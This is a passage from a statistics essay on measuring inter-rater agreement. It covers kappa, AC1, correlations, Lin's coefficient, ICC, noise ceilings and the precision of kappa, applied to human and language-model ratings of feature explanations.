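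Another problem is how people interpret AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorders and described the AC1 values with verbal grades devised for kappa. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot, so using the same grades for both makes the same data sound better under AC1. They leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale.

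Positive and negative agreement avoid the argument about chance by splitting percentage agreement in two. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend them because they answer a question doctors actually ask: if I say yes, how likely is a colleague to say yes as well? The formulas are

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

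For the sparse sample, positive agreement is 8/18 = 0.44 and negative agreement is 172/182 = 0.95. The raters agree well on which texts to reject but poorly on which to accept, and none of the single coefficients can capture this difference.

Positive and negative agreement still depend on prevalence, and neither corrects for chance. On the sparse sample, random raters would get 0.09 for positive agreement and 0.91 for negative. Correcting for chance gives (0.444 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.39 for positive agreement and (0.945 − 0.91) / (1 − 0.91) = 0.39 for negative. Both equal kappa, which makes the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa much less puzzling. Negative agreement is as high as 0.945 mainly because there were so many texts to reject.

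The best argument for keeping plain kappa is that it can be treated as a measure of reliability, the share of the variation in labels that reflects real differences between items, as Erdmann and colleagues suggest. De Vet and colleagues use the example of weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters when weighing adults, who differ by tens of kilograms, but it makes the same scales unsuitable for newborn babies. Similarly, when few texts fit an explanation, there is little real variation, and a handful of mistakes can outweigh it. Researchers who use raters to pick out the texts that fit an explanation need to know whether this has happened. A low kappa is a sign that it has, although kappa is imprecise in small samples, while AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa can be high even for a rater who never says yes. Researchers can then use positive and negative agreement to see whether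 raters agree less on yes or on no.

The dispute continues. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another coefficient, B, which divides the sum of the squared match counts by the sum of the products of the raters' totals. B is 0.89 for the sparse sample, but 0.25 for two raters who toss coins.

### What to report

Readers don't need to settle this dispute if a paper prints the four counts, because they can calculate every coefficient in this section from them. Percentage agreement and the two raters' yes rates are also enough. The share of texts that both raters accept is half of (first yes rate + second yes rate + agreement − 1), which for the sparse sample is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.90 − 1) / 2 = 0.04, and the other three shares follow by subtraction. With three or more raters, researchers should publish the individual labels.

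The counts are not enough to show how the raters would do on a different mix of texts. For that, a paper also needs to say how the researchers chose the texts, how often the feature activates in ordinary text, and what the counts were for activating and non-activating texts separately. Suppose the balanced sample breaks down like this:

| | 50 activating texts | 50 non-activating texts |
|---|---|---|
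| Both raters say yes | 44 | 1 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 3 | 2 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 2 | 3 |
| Both raters say no | 1 | 44 |

If the feature activates on 1 percent of ordinary texts, a reader can weight the first column by 0.01 and the second by 0.99. The share of texts that both raters accept becomes 0.01 × 44/50 + 0.99 × 1/50 = 0.029, and the other shares follow the same way. Agreement is still 90 percent, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.31.

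Even that estimate depends heavily on the one non-activating text that both raters accepted. If both had rejected it, the reweighted kappa would be 0.10. Researchers who want to predict agreement on ordinary text therefore need far more than 50 non-activating texts, even if 50 activating ones are enough.

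## When does a correlation show agreement?

Kappa and alpha need raters who use the same labels. A detection score of 0.74 and a human grade of 3 out of 4 are on different scales, so researchers compare such scores with correlations instead. Researchers also often use correlations when a person and a model both grade explanations from 1 to 5. Those grades can match, but a correlation may be high even when they don't.

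Pearson's correlation, the formula behind simulation scores, measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. The line can have any upward slope and start at any height. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but their correlation is 1. Chen proves the equivalent for simulation scores, so a model rater's score doesn't change if it predicts every activation ten times too high.

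Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. It is 1 whenever two sets of values put the items in the same order, even if the points follow a curve. For example, four explanations with human grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4 might have detection scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.95. Spearman's correlation is 1, but Pearson's is 0.88 because the first three scores are much closer together than the last two. Spearman is usually the safer choice for quality ratings, since the step from 1 to 2 may not represent the same improvement as the step from 3 to 4.

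### Choosing the better of two explanations

A researcher who wants to keep the better of two explanations for a feature only needs the scores to rank them correctly. A model that grades both explanations a point too low will still pick the right one. The wide buffer explanation scored 0.93 on detection and the narrow one scored 0.74. If people also prefer the wide one, the choice is correct regardless of what each score means on its own.

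A correlation across many features is weak evidence for this use, because it can be high just because people and the model agree on which features are easy to explain. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this problem when GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. With each prompt's average subtracted, the correlation fell to 0.27. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt gave 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

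Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly in a separate test on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21 to 61 percent.

The equivalent test for explanations is to ask people which of two explanations of the same feature is better, and count how often the automated score ranks the same one higher. Ties should count as half a match. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, used this rule to compare model judges with workers who had graded AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. One judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave different grades to only 5 percent of the pairs that the workers had ordered. It matched the workers' order on 63 percent of those, but with ties counted as half, its accuracy across all the pairs was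 51 percent, about chance.

### The right order with the wrong grades

If researchers want to report an average grade or the share of explanations that are good enough, they need raters to agree on the grades as well as the order. Suppose a person grades four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both correlations are 1, but the model's grade is always one point higher. If a grade of 4 or higher counts as good, the person accepts one explanation and the model accepts two.

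Lin's concordance coefficient takes such differences into account:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(\bar{X}-\bar{Y})^2}$$

In the example, the covariance and both variances are 1.25 and the means differ by 1, so Lin's coefficient is 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71. Quadratic-weighted kappa is also 0.71. *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* explains that Lin's coefficient equals Pearson's correlation multiplied by an accuracy factor. This factor falls when the raters' means differ, and also when one rater uses less of the scale than the other. If a person gives grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a model gives 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, the means are equal and the correlation is 1, but Lin's coefficient is 0.80.

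Lyu and Thompson found large differences of this kind. They compared 33 configurations of model judges with 4,501 grades from workers on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant an answer was acceptable. In 25 configurations, the judge ordered at least 60 percent of pairs as the workers did, with ties counted as half. The workers accepted 61.1 percent of the answers, while the judges accepted from 3.0 to 97.9 percent. One judge's average grade was only 0.12 points above the workers' average, but it accepted 78.4 percent of the answers because its grades clustered near the cutoff.

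Some automated scores also depend only on the order of the ratings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines detection as an AUC, which is the probability that an activating text gets a higher rating than a non-activating one. A lenient rater can have a perfect AUC, but accepting too many non-activating texts would lower the rater's balanced accuracy, which other studies call a detection score.

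When both raters use the same scale, comparing an agreement coefficient with a rank correlation can show whether they disagree about quality or only use the scale differently. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the two for three model judges. Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0.42 on one criterion, but the Spearman correlations were nearly identical to the alphas. The judges therefore disagreed about which answers were better, and adjusting their scales would not have helped much. If the Spearman correlations had been far higher than the alphas, the judges would have differed mainly in how they used the scale.

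### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a direct estimate of reliability:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between explanations}}{\text{variance between explanations} + \text{unwanted variance}}$$

There are several versions, which differ in what they count as unwanted. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, while the absolute agreement version includes it. For the grades 1 to 4 and 2 to 5, the estimated variance is 1.67 between explanations and 0.50 between raters, with no random error. The consistency ICC is 1.67 / 1.67 = 1, and the absolute agreement ICC is 1.67 / 2.17 = 0.77. (Lin's coefficient was 0.71 because its variances were divided by the number of explanations, and the ICC divides by one less. The difference disappears in large samples.)

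In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions, along with an older version that assumes no systematic differences between raters. If all three values are nearly equal, there is little sign of such differences. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, at least one rater is more lenient or severe than the others, and a paper should report both values. The distinction is useful for model raters because researchers can measure and subtract a constant shift, but not random disagreement.

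A model can both score too high and rank answers differently from people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two people was 0.967. Two small model judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the answers on average 23 and 9.5 points higher than people did, and their correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340. Subtracting the excess points would not have corrected the order of their scores. When the models scored the same answer three times, they gave identical scores in 97 and 92 percent of cases, so a model's agreement with itself does not show that it agrees with people.

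### One rater or the average of several

The average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating because some of the errors cancel out. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

A single-rater reliability of 0.5 means that the expected correlation between two individual raters is 0.5. Averaging the scores of three such raters raises the reliability to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, which is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of three, although the individual raters agree no more than before.

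A study can therefore look much better if it reports only the figure for averages. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 participants rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for one rater and 0.99 for the average of all 265. The higher figure is appropriate if the conclusions rest on that average, but researchers who plan to have one person rate new items need the single-rater figure. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarizes a guideline by Koo and Li, under which researchers should state whether an ICC is for one rating or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, which statistical model they used, and the confidence interval.

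High reliability can require many raters. In *SCRIBE* (2026), people rated 323 items with and without context. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would have taken about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it.

The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is doubtful for repeated runs of one model. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that GPT-5's ratings followed the human average about as closely as the average of two randomly chosen people. Averaging more people's ratings improved the match substantially, but averaging several model judges helped only a little.

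### The ceiling that noisy ratings impose

Even a perfect automated score can't have a correlation of 1 with noisy human ratings. Suppose a human rating $X$ is the sum of the explanation's true quality $T$ and an error that is unrelated to it. The covariance of $T$ and $X$ is then just the variance of $T$, so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(T,X) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}} = \sqrt{R}$$

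If the reliability of the human ratings is 0.64, a scorer that gave every explanation its true quality as a grade would have an expected correlation of 0.8 with them, a limit known as the noise ceiling. "True quality" here means only the average grade that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the ceiling for cases where some items are harder to rate than others, and suggests estimating it from at least 50 items with three ratings each.

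The ceiling on a model's correlation with one person's ratings is higher than the correlation between two people. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.64, a second person's ratings will correlate with them at about 0.64, because both sets contain errors. The ceiling is 0.8, the square root of the reliability. A model with a correlation of 0.7 would therefore correlate with the first person's ratings better than the second person's do, without being an especially good rater.

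Comparing a model with a majority vote gives it a similar advantage. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied about 10,000 pairs of sentences for which five people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and a model's majority label. On the 58 percent of pairs where all five people agreed, alpha was 1.00 among the people and 0.83 between their label and the model's. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because choosing unanimous pairs guarantees the human 1.00, but it shows that the model made mistakes on pairs that people found clear, which the overall figures had hidden.

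### Correction for attenuation

Noise lowers, or attenuates, correlations. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would have been without noise by dividing the observed one by the square root of each side's reliability:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{human}}\,R_{\text{model}}}}$$

Many studies correct only for noise in the human ratings, by dividing the observed correlation by the noise ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares human ratings of images with a model's estimates of how safe the streets look. The observed correlation was 0.262 and the ceiling was 0.737, so the corrected correlation was 0.262 / 0.737 = 0.355.

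The corrected correlation is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. If the observed correlation is 0.70 and a small study underestimates the reliability at 0.40, the corrected value is 0.70 / √0.40 ≈ 1.11, which is impossible for a correlation. An error that produced 0.95 would be just as serious but much harder to notice.

People can also mistake a corrected value for a human standard. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency grades from 80 raters, whose average had a reliability of 0.979. The ceiling for correlation with that average was therefore 0.99, but one trained rater's grades correlated with it at only about 0.62. The automated grader's corrected value was 0.83, which the paper warns is not the level a human achieves.

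Automated scores are also noisy because they depend on which texts the researchers use. Chen used the commercial model Jev to compute simulation scores for 49 features on two sets of texts. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732. By splitting each set in half, Chen estimated ceilings of 0.925 and 0.888 for this correlation, so noise within the sets explains only part of the disagreement between the scores.

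The most serious risk is that reliable ratings may measure the wrong thing. In Narayanan's *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one model's scores for 1,600 summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. Both panels were reliable, at 0.79 and 0.83 for coherence, so correcting for noise would leave the 0.04 almost unchanged. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's scores did. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article being summarized but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they were useless for comparing systems.

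The experts had also seen each other's scores before their second round of rating. Seeing those scores can raise reliability, and with it the noise ceiling, without making anyone's judgment more accurate.

### Extreme samples and tied grades

A correlation also depends on how much the explanations in the sample differ in quality. Suppose a person grades four middling explanations 2, 4, 2 and 4, while a model grades them 4, 2, 2 and 4. The correlation is 0. If the sample also includes two terrible explanations that both raters grade 1 and two excellent ones that both grade 5, the correlation rises to 0.80, although the model is no better at judging the middling ones.

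The same thing can happen in real data when researchers split a varied sample into groups. Cumlin tested a model that predicts the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.873 over 2,500 clips, but 0.621 for the clean clips and 0.392 for those with bursts of distortion. The noise ceiling also fell, from 0.954 to 0.816 and 0.701 respectively. Clips within a group probably differ less in quality, which would lower both the correlation and the ceiling, though the model may also be worse at judging these clips.

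Liu and colleagues chose their 40 features to include low, middle and high automated scores, and the two researchers' grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.865. This design tests the whole scale, but the correlation would probably be lower for a random sample in which most explanations were mediocre. Papers should report how they chose the explanations and how widely the grades were spread. It also helps to report the average absolute difference between two raters' grades, which doesn't rise merely because the sample includes more extreme cases.

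A correlation may be undefined when scores vary too little. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), a model gave every response the top score for being understandable, and people also gave high scores with very little variation. The correlation was undefined because the model's scores had no variance, even though the raters largely agreed.

Short scales cause a different problem for Spearman's correlation. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if raters grade 100 items from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a grade. Spearman's method gives tied items the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose six explanations have six different detection scores, and a person gives the lower three a 3 and the upper three a 4. No pair is in the wrong order, but the correlation is 0.88. If the person instead gives the best explanation a 5 and all the others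 a 4, the correlation drops to 0.65. A modest Spearman correlation may therefore reflect a coarse scale rather than a bad automated score. Researchers can check by counting how many pairs are in the right order, in the wrong order, or tied.

### Single texts and feature averages

A correlation also depends on whether researchers compare ratings of single texts or averages for whole features. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) found that changing how correlations were calculated changed the rankings of automatic metrics for generated text, and that changing how scores were grouped had the largest effect.

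Averaging grades over texts usually raises the correlation between raters. Suppose two raters' grades for single texts have a correlation of 0.2. If the raters agree only about which features have better explanations, and everything else is independent noise, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of 2 / 2.8 = 0.71 between feature averages over ten texts, even though the raters are no better at grading each text. In practice, the gain may be smaller because a rater who misunderstands an explanation will misjudge many of its texts in the same way, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

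Correlations for single items and for averages can move in opposite directions. Lyu and Thompson changed one judge's prompt so that the judge saw example grades and rated all the answers to a task together. Its Spearman correlation with the workers' grades for single answers rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with their average grades for whole occupations fell from 0.254 to 0.087. The judge's grades now depended more on how an answer ranked among answers to the same task, so they contained less information about which occupations had better answers overall. The occupation averages were unreliable, but the drop also appeared in a second set of tasks and workers.

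Simulation scores have a similar ambiguity because they pool the tokens of all the texts. A model rater can score higher by predicting which texts activate the feature or by predicting where in a text it activates. Chen calculated the score for an artificial predictor that assigned every token the actual average activation of its text. This predictor could not distinguish between tokens in the same text, yet it scored an average of 0.288 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen therefore recommends reporting the correlation within texts alongside the pooled score.

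## What does a kappa of 0.6 or 0.8 mean in practice?

To decide whether a kappa is high enough, most researchers compare it with one of a few published cut-offs. The best known come from medical statistics and the study of mass media in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The most familiar labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Their example is a study in which two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted patients into four categories from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same category for 43 percent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of the New Orleans patients. The printed counts give kappas of 0.21 and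 0.30, which both count as "fair" even though the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group. Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their own wording consistent, called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing this one example.

Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha are stricter. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual page for the text-coding software ATLAS.ti, summarizes his advice that researchers should reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and can usually accept data with an alpha of at least 0.800. They should be stricter if a mistake could endanger someone's life.

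Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when the reliability of the coding is below 0.8. This is a practical reason to want reliable coding, but it doesn't justify 0.8 in particular. If two variables have a true correlation of 0.30 and raters code each with a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation will be about 0.24. With a reliability of 0.75, it will be about 0.23. Whether either is statistically significant depends mostly on the sample size.

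Krippendorff recalls that his interest in reliability grew out of a study of violence on American television for the Surgeon General's Office. The results were to go before congressional hearings, where opponents were likely to question them. He was cautious about the lower cut-off from the start, and by 2004 he considered even 0.800 a low standard.

Later authors moved the labels in both directions. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints a version by Altman from 1991, which replaces "substantial" with "good" and "almost perfect" with "very good". McHugh proposed a more demanding scale. The medical study *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* used both her scale and Landis and Koch's to interpret the same kappas. The wording of a conclusion can therefore depend on which scale the researchers cite:

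| Value | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh | Krippendorff (for alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Fair | Fair | Minimal | Reject |
| 0.50 | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Reject |
| 0.70 | Substantial | Good | Moderate | Tentative conclusions only |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Very good | Strong | Usually accept |

Some minimums are much lower. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* mentions a proposal to accept clinical tests with a kappa above 0.40, because a less reliable test can still help a clinician decide. Omar and colleagues ask for agreement of only 0.2 among human annotators, since their test compares a model with those humans instead of with a fixed cut-off.

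A fixed scale for kappa can't account for the proportion of texts that fit. In Erdmann and colleagues' model, the agreement between two equally careful raters would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale when the texts are balanced (kappa = 0.81), but "slight" when only 1 percent of them fit (kappa = 0.14).

Even the experts whose judgments serve as the reference can fall short of a fixed cut-off. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts and model judges decided whether answers stated particular claims. The researchers had decided in advance to call a judge adequate based on floors of 0.80 and 0.667. The experts' alpha with each other was 0.53 for whether a claim was stated and 0.49 for a version with three labels. The two model judges, Sonnet 5 and Jev, had average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with an expert, compared with an average of 0.48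 between two experts. All of these values were below both floors, so neither the model judges nor the experts qualified as adequate.

### Kappa as an error rate

According to the University of York page, kappa is hard to interpret in terms of the precision of a single observation. With some simplifying assumptions, though, we can work out how many mistakes each rater makes.

Suppose that half the texts fit their explanations, and that two raters each give the wrong label with probability $e$. The probability is the same for every text, and one rater's mistakes have no connection with the other's. The raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

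$$A_o = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e + 2e^2$$

Each rater wrongly accepts about as many texts as they wrongly reject, so they still say yes to half of them. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and

$$\kappa = \frac{(1 - 2e + 2e^2) - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 1 - 4e + 4e^2 = (1-2e)^2$$

Solving for the error rate gives $e = (1-\sqrt{\kappa})/2$. For a kappa of 0.8, the square root is 0.894 and $e$ is 0.053.

| Kappa | Matching labels | Errors by each rater |
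|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 5.3% |
| 0.667 | 83% | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 11.3% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 18.4% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 27.6% |

The range that Landis and Koch call substantial thus runs from about one mistake in nine texts to one in nineteen.

If the texts aren't balanced, the formula gives error rates that are too high. For a kappa of 0.14, it gives 31 percent for each rater, but the raters in Erdmann and colleagues' model had that kappa with an error rate of 5 percent. It is better to start from the percentage agreement, which in this model doesn't depend on the mix of texts. The error rate is then $(1-\sqrt{2A_o-1})/2$. Lasy and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 between their two human raters, which would imply an error rate of 15 percent if the texts were balanced. Their labels were unbalanced, however, and the agreement of 81 percent implies an error rate of about 11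 percent.

Two raters may also differ in skill. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ on balanced texts, kappa is $(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$. Kappa alone can't distinguish two people who are each wrong 11 percent of the time from a person who is never wrong and a model that is wrong 20 percent of the time, because the expected kappa is about 0.6 for both pairs.

By the same formula, a floor of 0.80 was demanding for the judges of the scientific answers. If two experts have a kappa of 0.48 with each other and are equally accurate, $1-2e$ is about 0.69 for each. Assuming balanced labels and independent errors, a judge who never made a mistake would have an expected kappa of 0.69 with either expert, which is below the floor.

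The least realistic assumption is probably that every text is equally difficult. The ATLAS.ti manual instead interprets an alpha of 0.800 to mean that raters coded 80 percent of the data better than chance. This would be true if both raters knew the answer for the same 80 percent of the texts and tossed a coin for the rest. Each rater would then be wrong on 10 percent of the texts, nearly twice the figure in the table. With a kappa of 0.6, both would guess on 40 texts out of 100, agree on 20 of those by luck, and each get 20 wrong.

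Real raters probably fall somewhere between the two models, because a few texts confuse nearly everyone and the rest rarely cause trouble. A kappa of 0.6 on balanced texts is therefore compatible with error rates of 11 to 20 percent, or more if the raters share a misreading. Some texts may have no right answer. The explanation about American football positions, for instance, leaves unclear whether a sentence about tackles fits, so it makes little sense to call either rater wrong when two disagree about it.

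### How much error is tolerable?

An error rate of 11 percent may be harmless or serious, depending on what researchers do with the ratings. One common use is to compare two dictionaries by their pass rates, meaning the share of explanations that a rater accepts as good. If a share $p$ of the explanations is really good, a rater with error rate $e$ passes

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e)$$

Suppose that 70 percent of dictionary A's explanations are good and 60 percent of dictionary B's are. A rater who is wrong 11 percent of the time will pass 65.6 percent of A's and 57.8 percent of B's. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.8 because random error at rate $e$ multiplies it by $1-2e$, here 0.78. A still ranks above B, as it would at any error rate below one half.

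Random error means that more ratings are needed to detect a gap. If the gap has shrunk to 0.78 of its true size, detecting it takes roughly $1/0.78^2$, or 1.6, times as many ratings. On balanced items, this factor is $1/\kappa$, so raters with a kappa of 0.4 would need to rate about two and a half times as many explanations as perfect raters. That may be practical when the rater is a model.

More ratings won't fix a comparison between dictionaries if the error rate differs between them. For example, the bad explanations for dictionary B might be long and sound convincing, so that raters pass 30 percent of them but are wrong only 5 percent of the time everywhere else. The table compares such raters with less careful ones whose mistakes are random. Kappa is calculated for two raters of the same kind who make independent errors and rate equal numbers of explanations from each dictionary.

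| | Truly good | Passed with 18% random errors | Passed with leniency towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | 70% | 63% | 68% |
| Dictionary B | 60% | 56% | 69% |
| Kappa between two raters | – | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The raters with the higher kappa get the order wrong. Their agreement is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, while the raters who get the order right reach only "fair" agreement.

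Reidsma and Carletta found a similar pattern when they simulated how rating errors affect a neural network trained on the ratings. They created 3,000 items with known labels in five categories, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained the network on 2,000 items and compared its predictions for the other 1,000 with both the corrupted and the true labels. When the coders' mistakes were random, the network matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones. It had filtered out much of the noise, so testing it against the corrupted labels underestimated its accuracy.

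When the coders instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its measured accuracy was too high because the test labels contained the same bias. If the relation between the input and the true label was very strong, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate relation, it happened at kappa values that researchers usually tolerate, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can guarantee that data are fit for use, and that researchers should look for patterns in the disagreements.

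Researchers comparing dictionaries can do a simple check by calculating kappa separately for each one. In the example above, the lenient raters have a kappa of 0.78 on dictionary A and 0.47 on dictionary B, a difference that can't be seen in the combined kappa of 0.63. Reidsma and Carletta suggest also taking only the items on which two raters disagree and testing whether the raters' labels are related, since random mistakes would leave no relation. This second check works for scales with several categories but not for yes-or-no labels, because two raters who disagree on a yes-or-no question always give opposite answers.

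A rater who is wrong 11 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of misjudging any particular explanation, and averaging over other explanations doesn't reduce that chance. A researcher who needs a verdict on one explanation can reduce it by asking more raters about that explanation, as long as their errors are independent. A majority of three such raters would be wrong about 3 percent of the time.

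Finding rare good explanations is harder still. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 explanations are good. A rater who misjudges 11 percent of both the good and the bad explanations passes 89 good ones and 99 bad ones, so more than half of those passed are bad. With a 5 percent error rate, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.81 on balanced items, the rater passes 95 good explanations and 45 bad ones, so about a third of those passed are still bad. Researchers who want to keep only good explanations may therefore need a kappa above the usual 0.8, while those who compare average pass rates can accept a lower kappa if the errors are random.

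### How precise is a kappa?

All of this assumes that the kappa is known exactly, but studies estimate it from a sample. A rough standard error follows from the formula for kappa. If chance agreement is treated as fixed, the only uncertain quantity is the observed agreement $A_o$, whose standard error over $N$ independent texts is $\sqrt{A_o(1-A_o)/N}$. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by $1-A_e$, so the standard error is divided by the same amount. The reference site Medical Algorithms gives the result as

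$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \sqrt{\frac{A_o(1-A_o)}{N(1-A_e)^2}}$$

The two human raters in Lasy and colleagues' study gave the same label to 81 percent of 150 texts, and their kappa implies a chance agreement of about 0.62. The standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{150 \times 0.38^2}} = 0.084$$

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 0.32 to 0.65. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement could be fair, moderate or substantial.

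The true uncertainty may be larger. Lasy and colleagues recalculated kappa over repeated resamples of their data and report a standard deviation of 0.165, about twice the formula's result. An interval based on that figure would run from 0.16 (slight agreement) to 0.81 (almost perfect agreement).

One possible reason is that their 150 texts belong to only 25 explanations, six texts each, so the labels aren't independent. In an extreme case, two raters might disagree on all six texts for five of the explanations and agree on every text for the other 20. Agreement would be 80 percent, and the formula for independent texts would give a standard error of 0.033. But this case has only 25 independent results, so the correct standard error is about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/25} = 0.08$.

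Most real data are less extreme. If each explanation has $m$ texts and disagreements on the same explanation have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With six texts, it would double only if $\rho$ were 0.6, which is high. Lasy and colleagues don't describe their resampling method where they report the result. If their resamples were smaller than the original data, that would also have increased the spread.

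When texts are grouped by feature, it is better to resample whole features. With 25 features, researchers draw 25 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the texts and labels for each feature they draw, calculate kappa, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the kappas forms the confidence interval. If the raters disagree mostly about a few confusing explanations, some resamples will contain several copies of these and others none, so the interval will be suitably wide. Resampling the 150 texts one at a time would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow.

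Hayes and Krippendorff recommend resampling for alpha, and their example shows why a cut-off should apply to the lower end of the interval. Five observers rated how competitive a political challenger appeared in 40 newspaper articles. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 was 95 percent, but the probability that it was below 0.70 was only about 1 percent. The data therefore support a claim that reliability exceeds 0.70. (Their program resamples pairs of judgments, not whole articles, so the interval may be somewhat too narrow.)

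Hayes and Krippendorff also explain that agreement significantly better than chance isn't enough, because raters can easily pass that test and still disagree too often for anyone to rely on their labels. The remaining disagreement must be tolerable for the conclusions the researchers want to draw.

Gwet raises the same objection to verbal labels in a chapter on the AgreeStat site. A high estimate from a few items may be a poor guide to the true level of agreement, so he proposes a method for choosing the label that accounts for the number of subjects, raters and categories. Lasy and colleagues' comparison of human raters with the model illustrates this problem. Kappa was 0.60, on the border between moderate and substantial, but with a standard deviation of 0.15 the lower end of the interval is about 0.31. The result therefore doesn't establish that kappa is above 0.4, let alone 0.6.

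The number of texts needed to support "above 0.6" depends heavily on how far above it the estimate is. For balanced, independent texts, the rough formula gives these minimums:

| Kappa in the sample | Texts needed for a lower limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35 |
| 0.70 | 196 |
| 0.65 | 888 |

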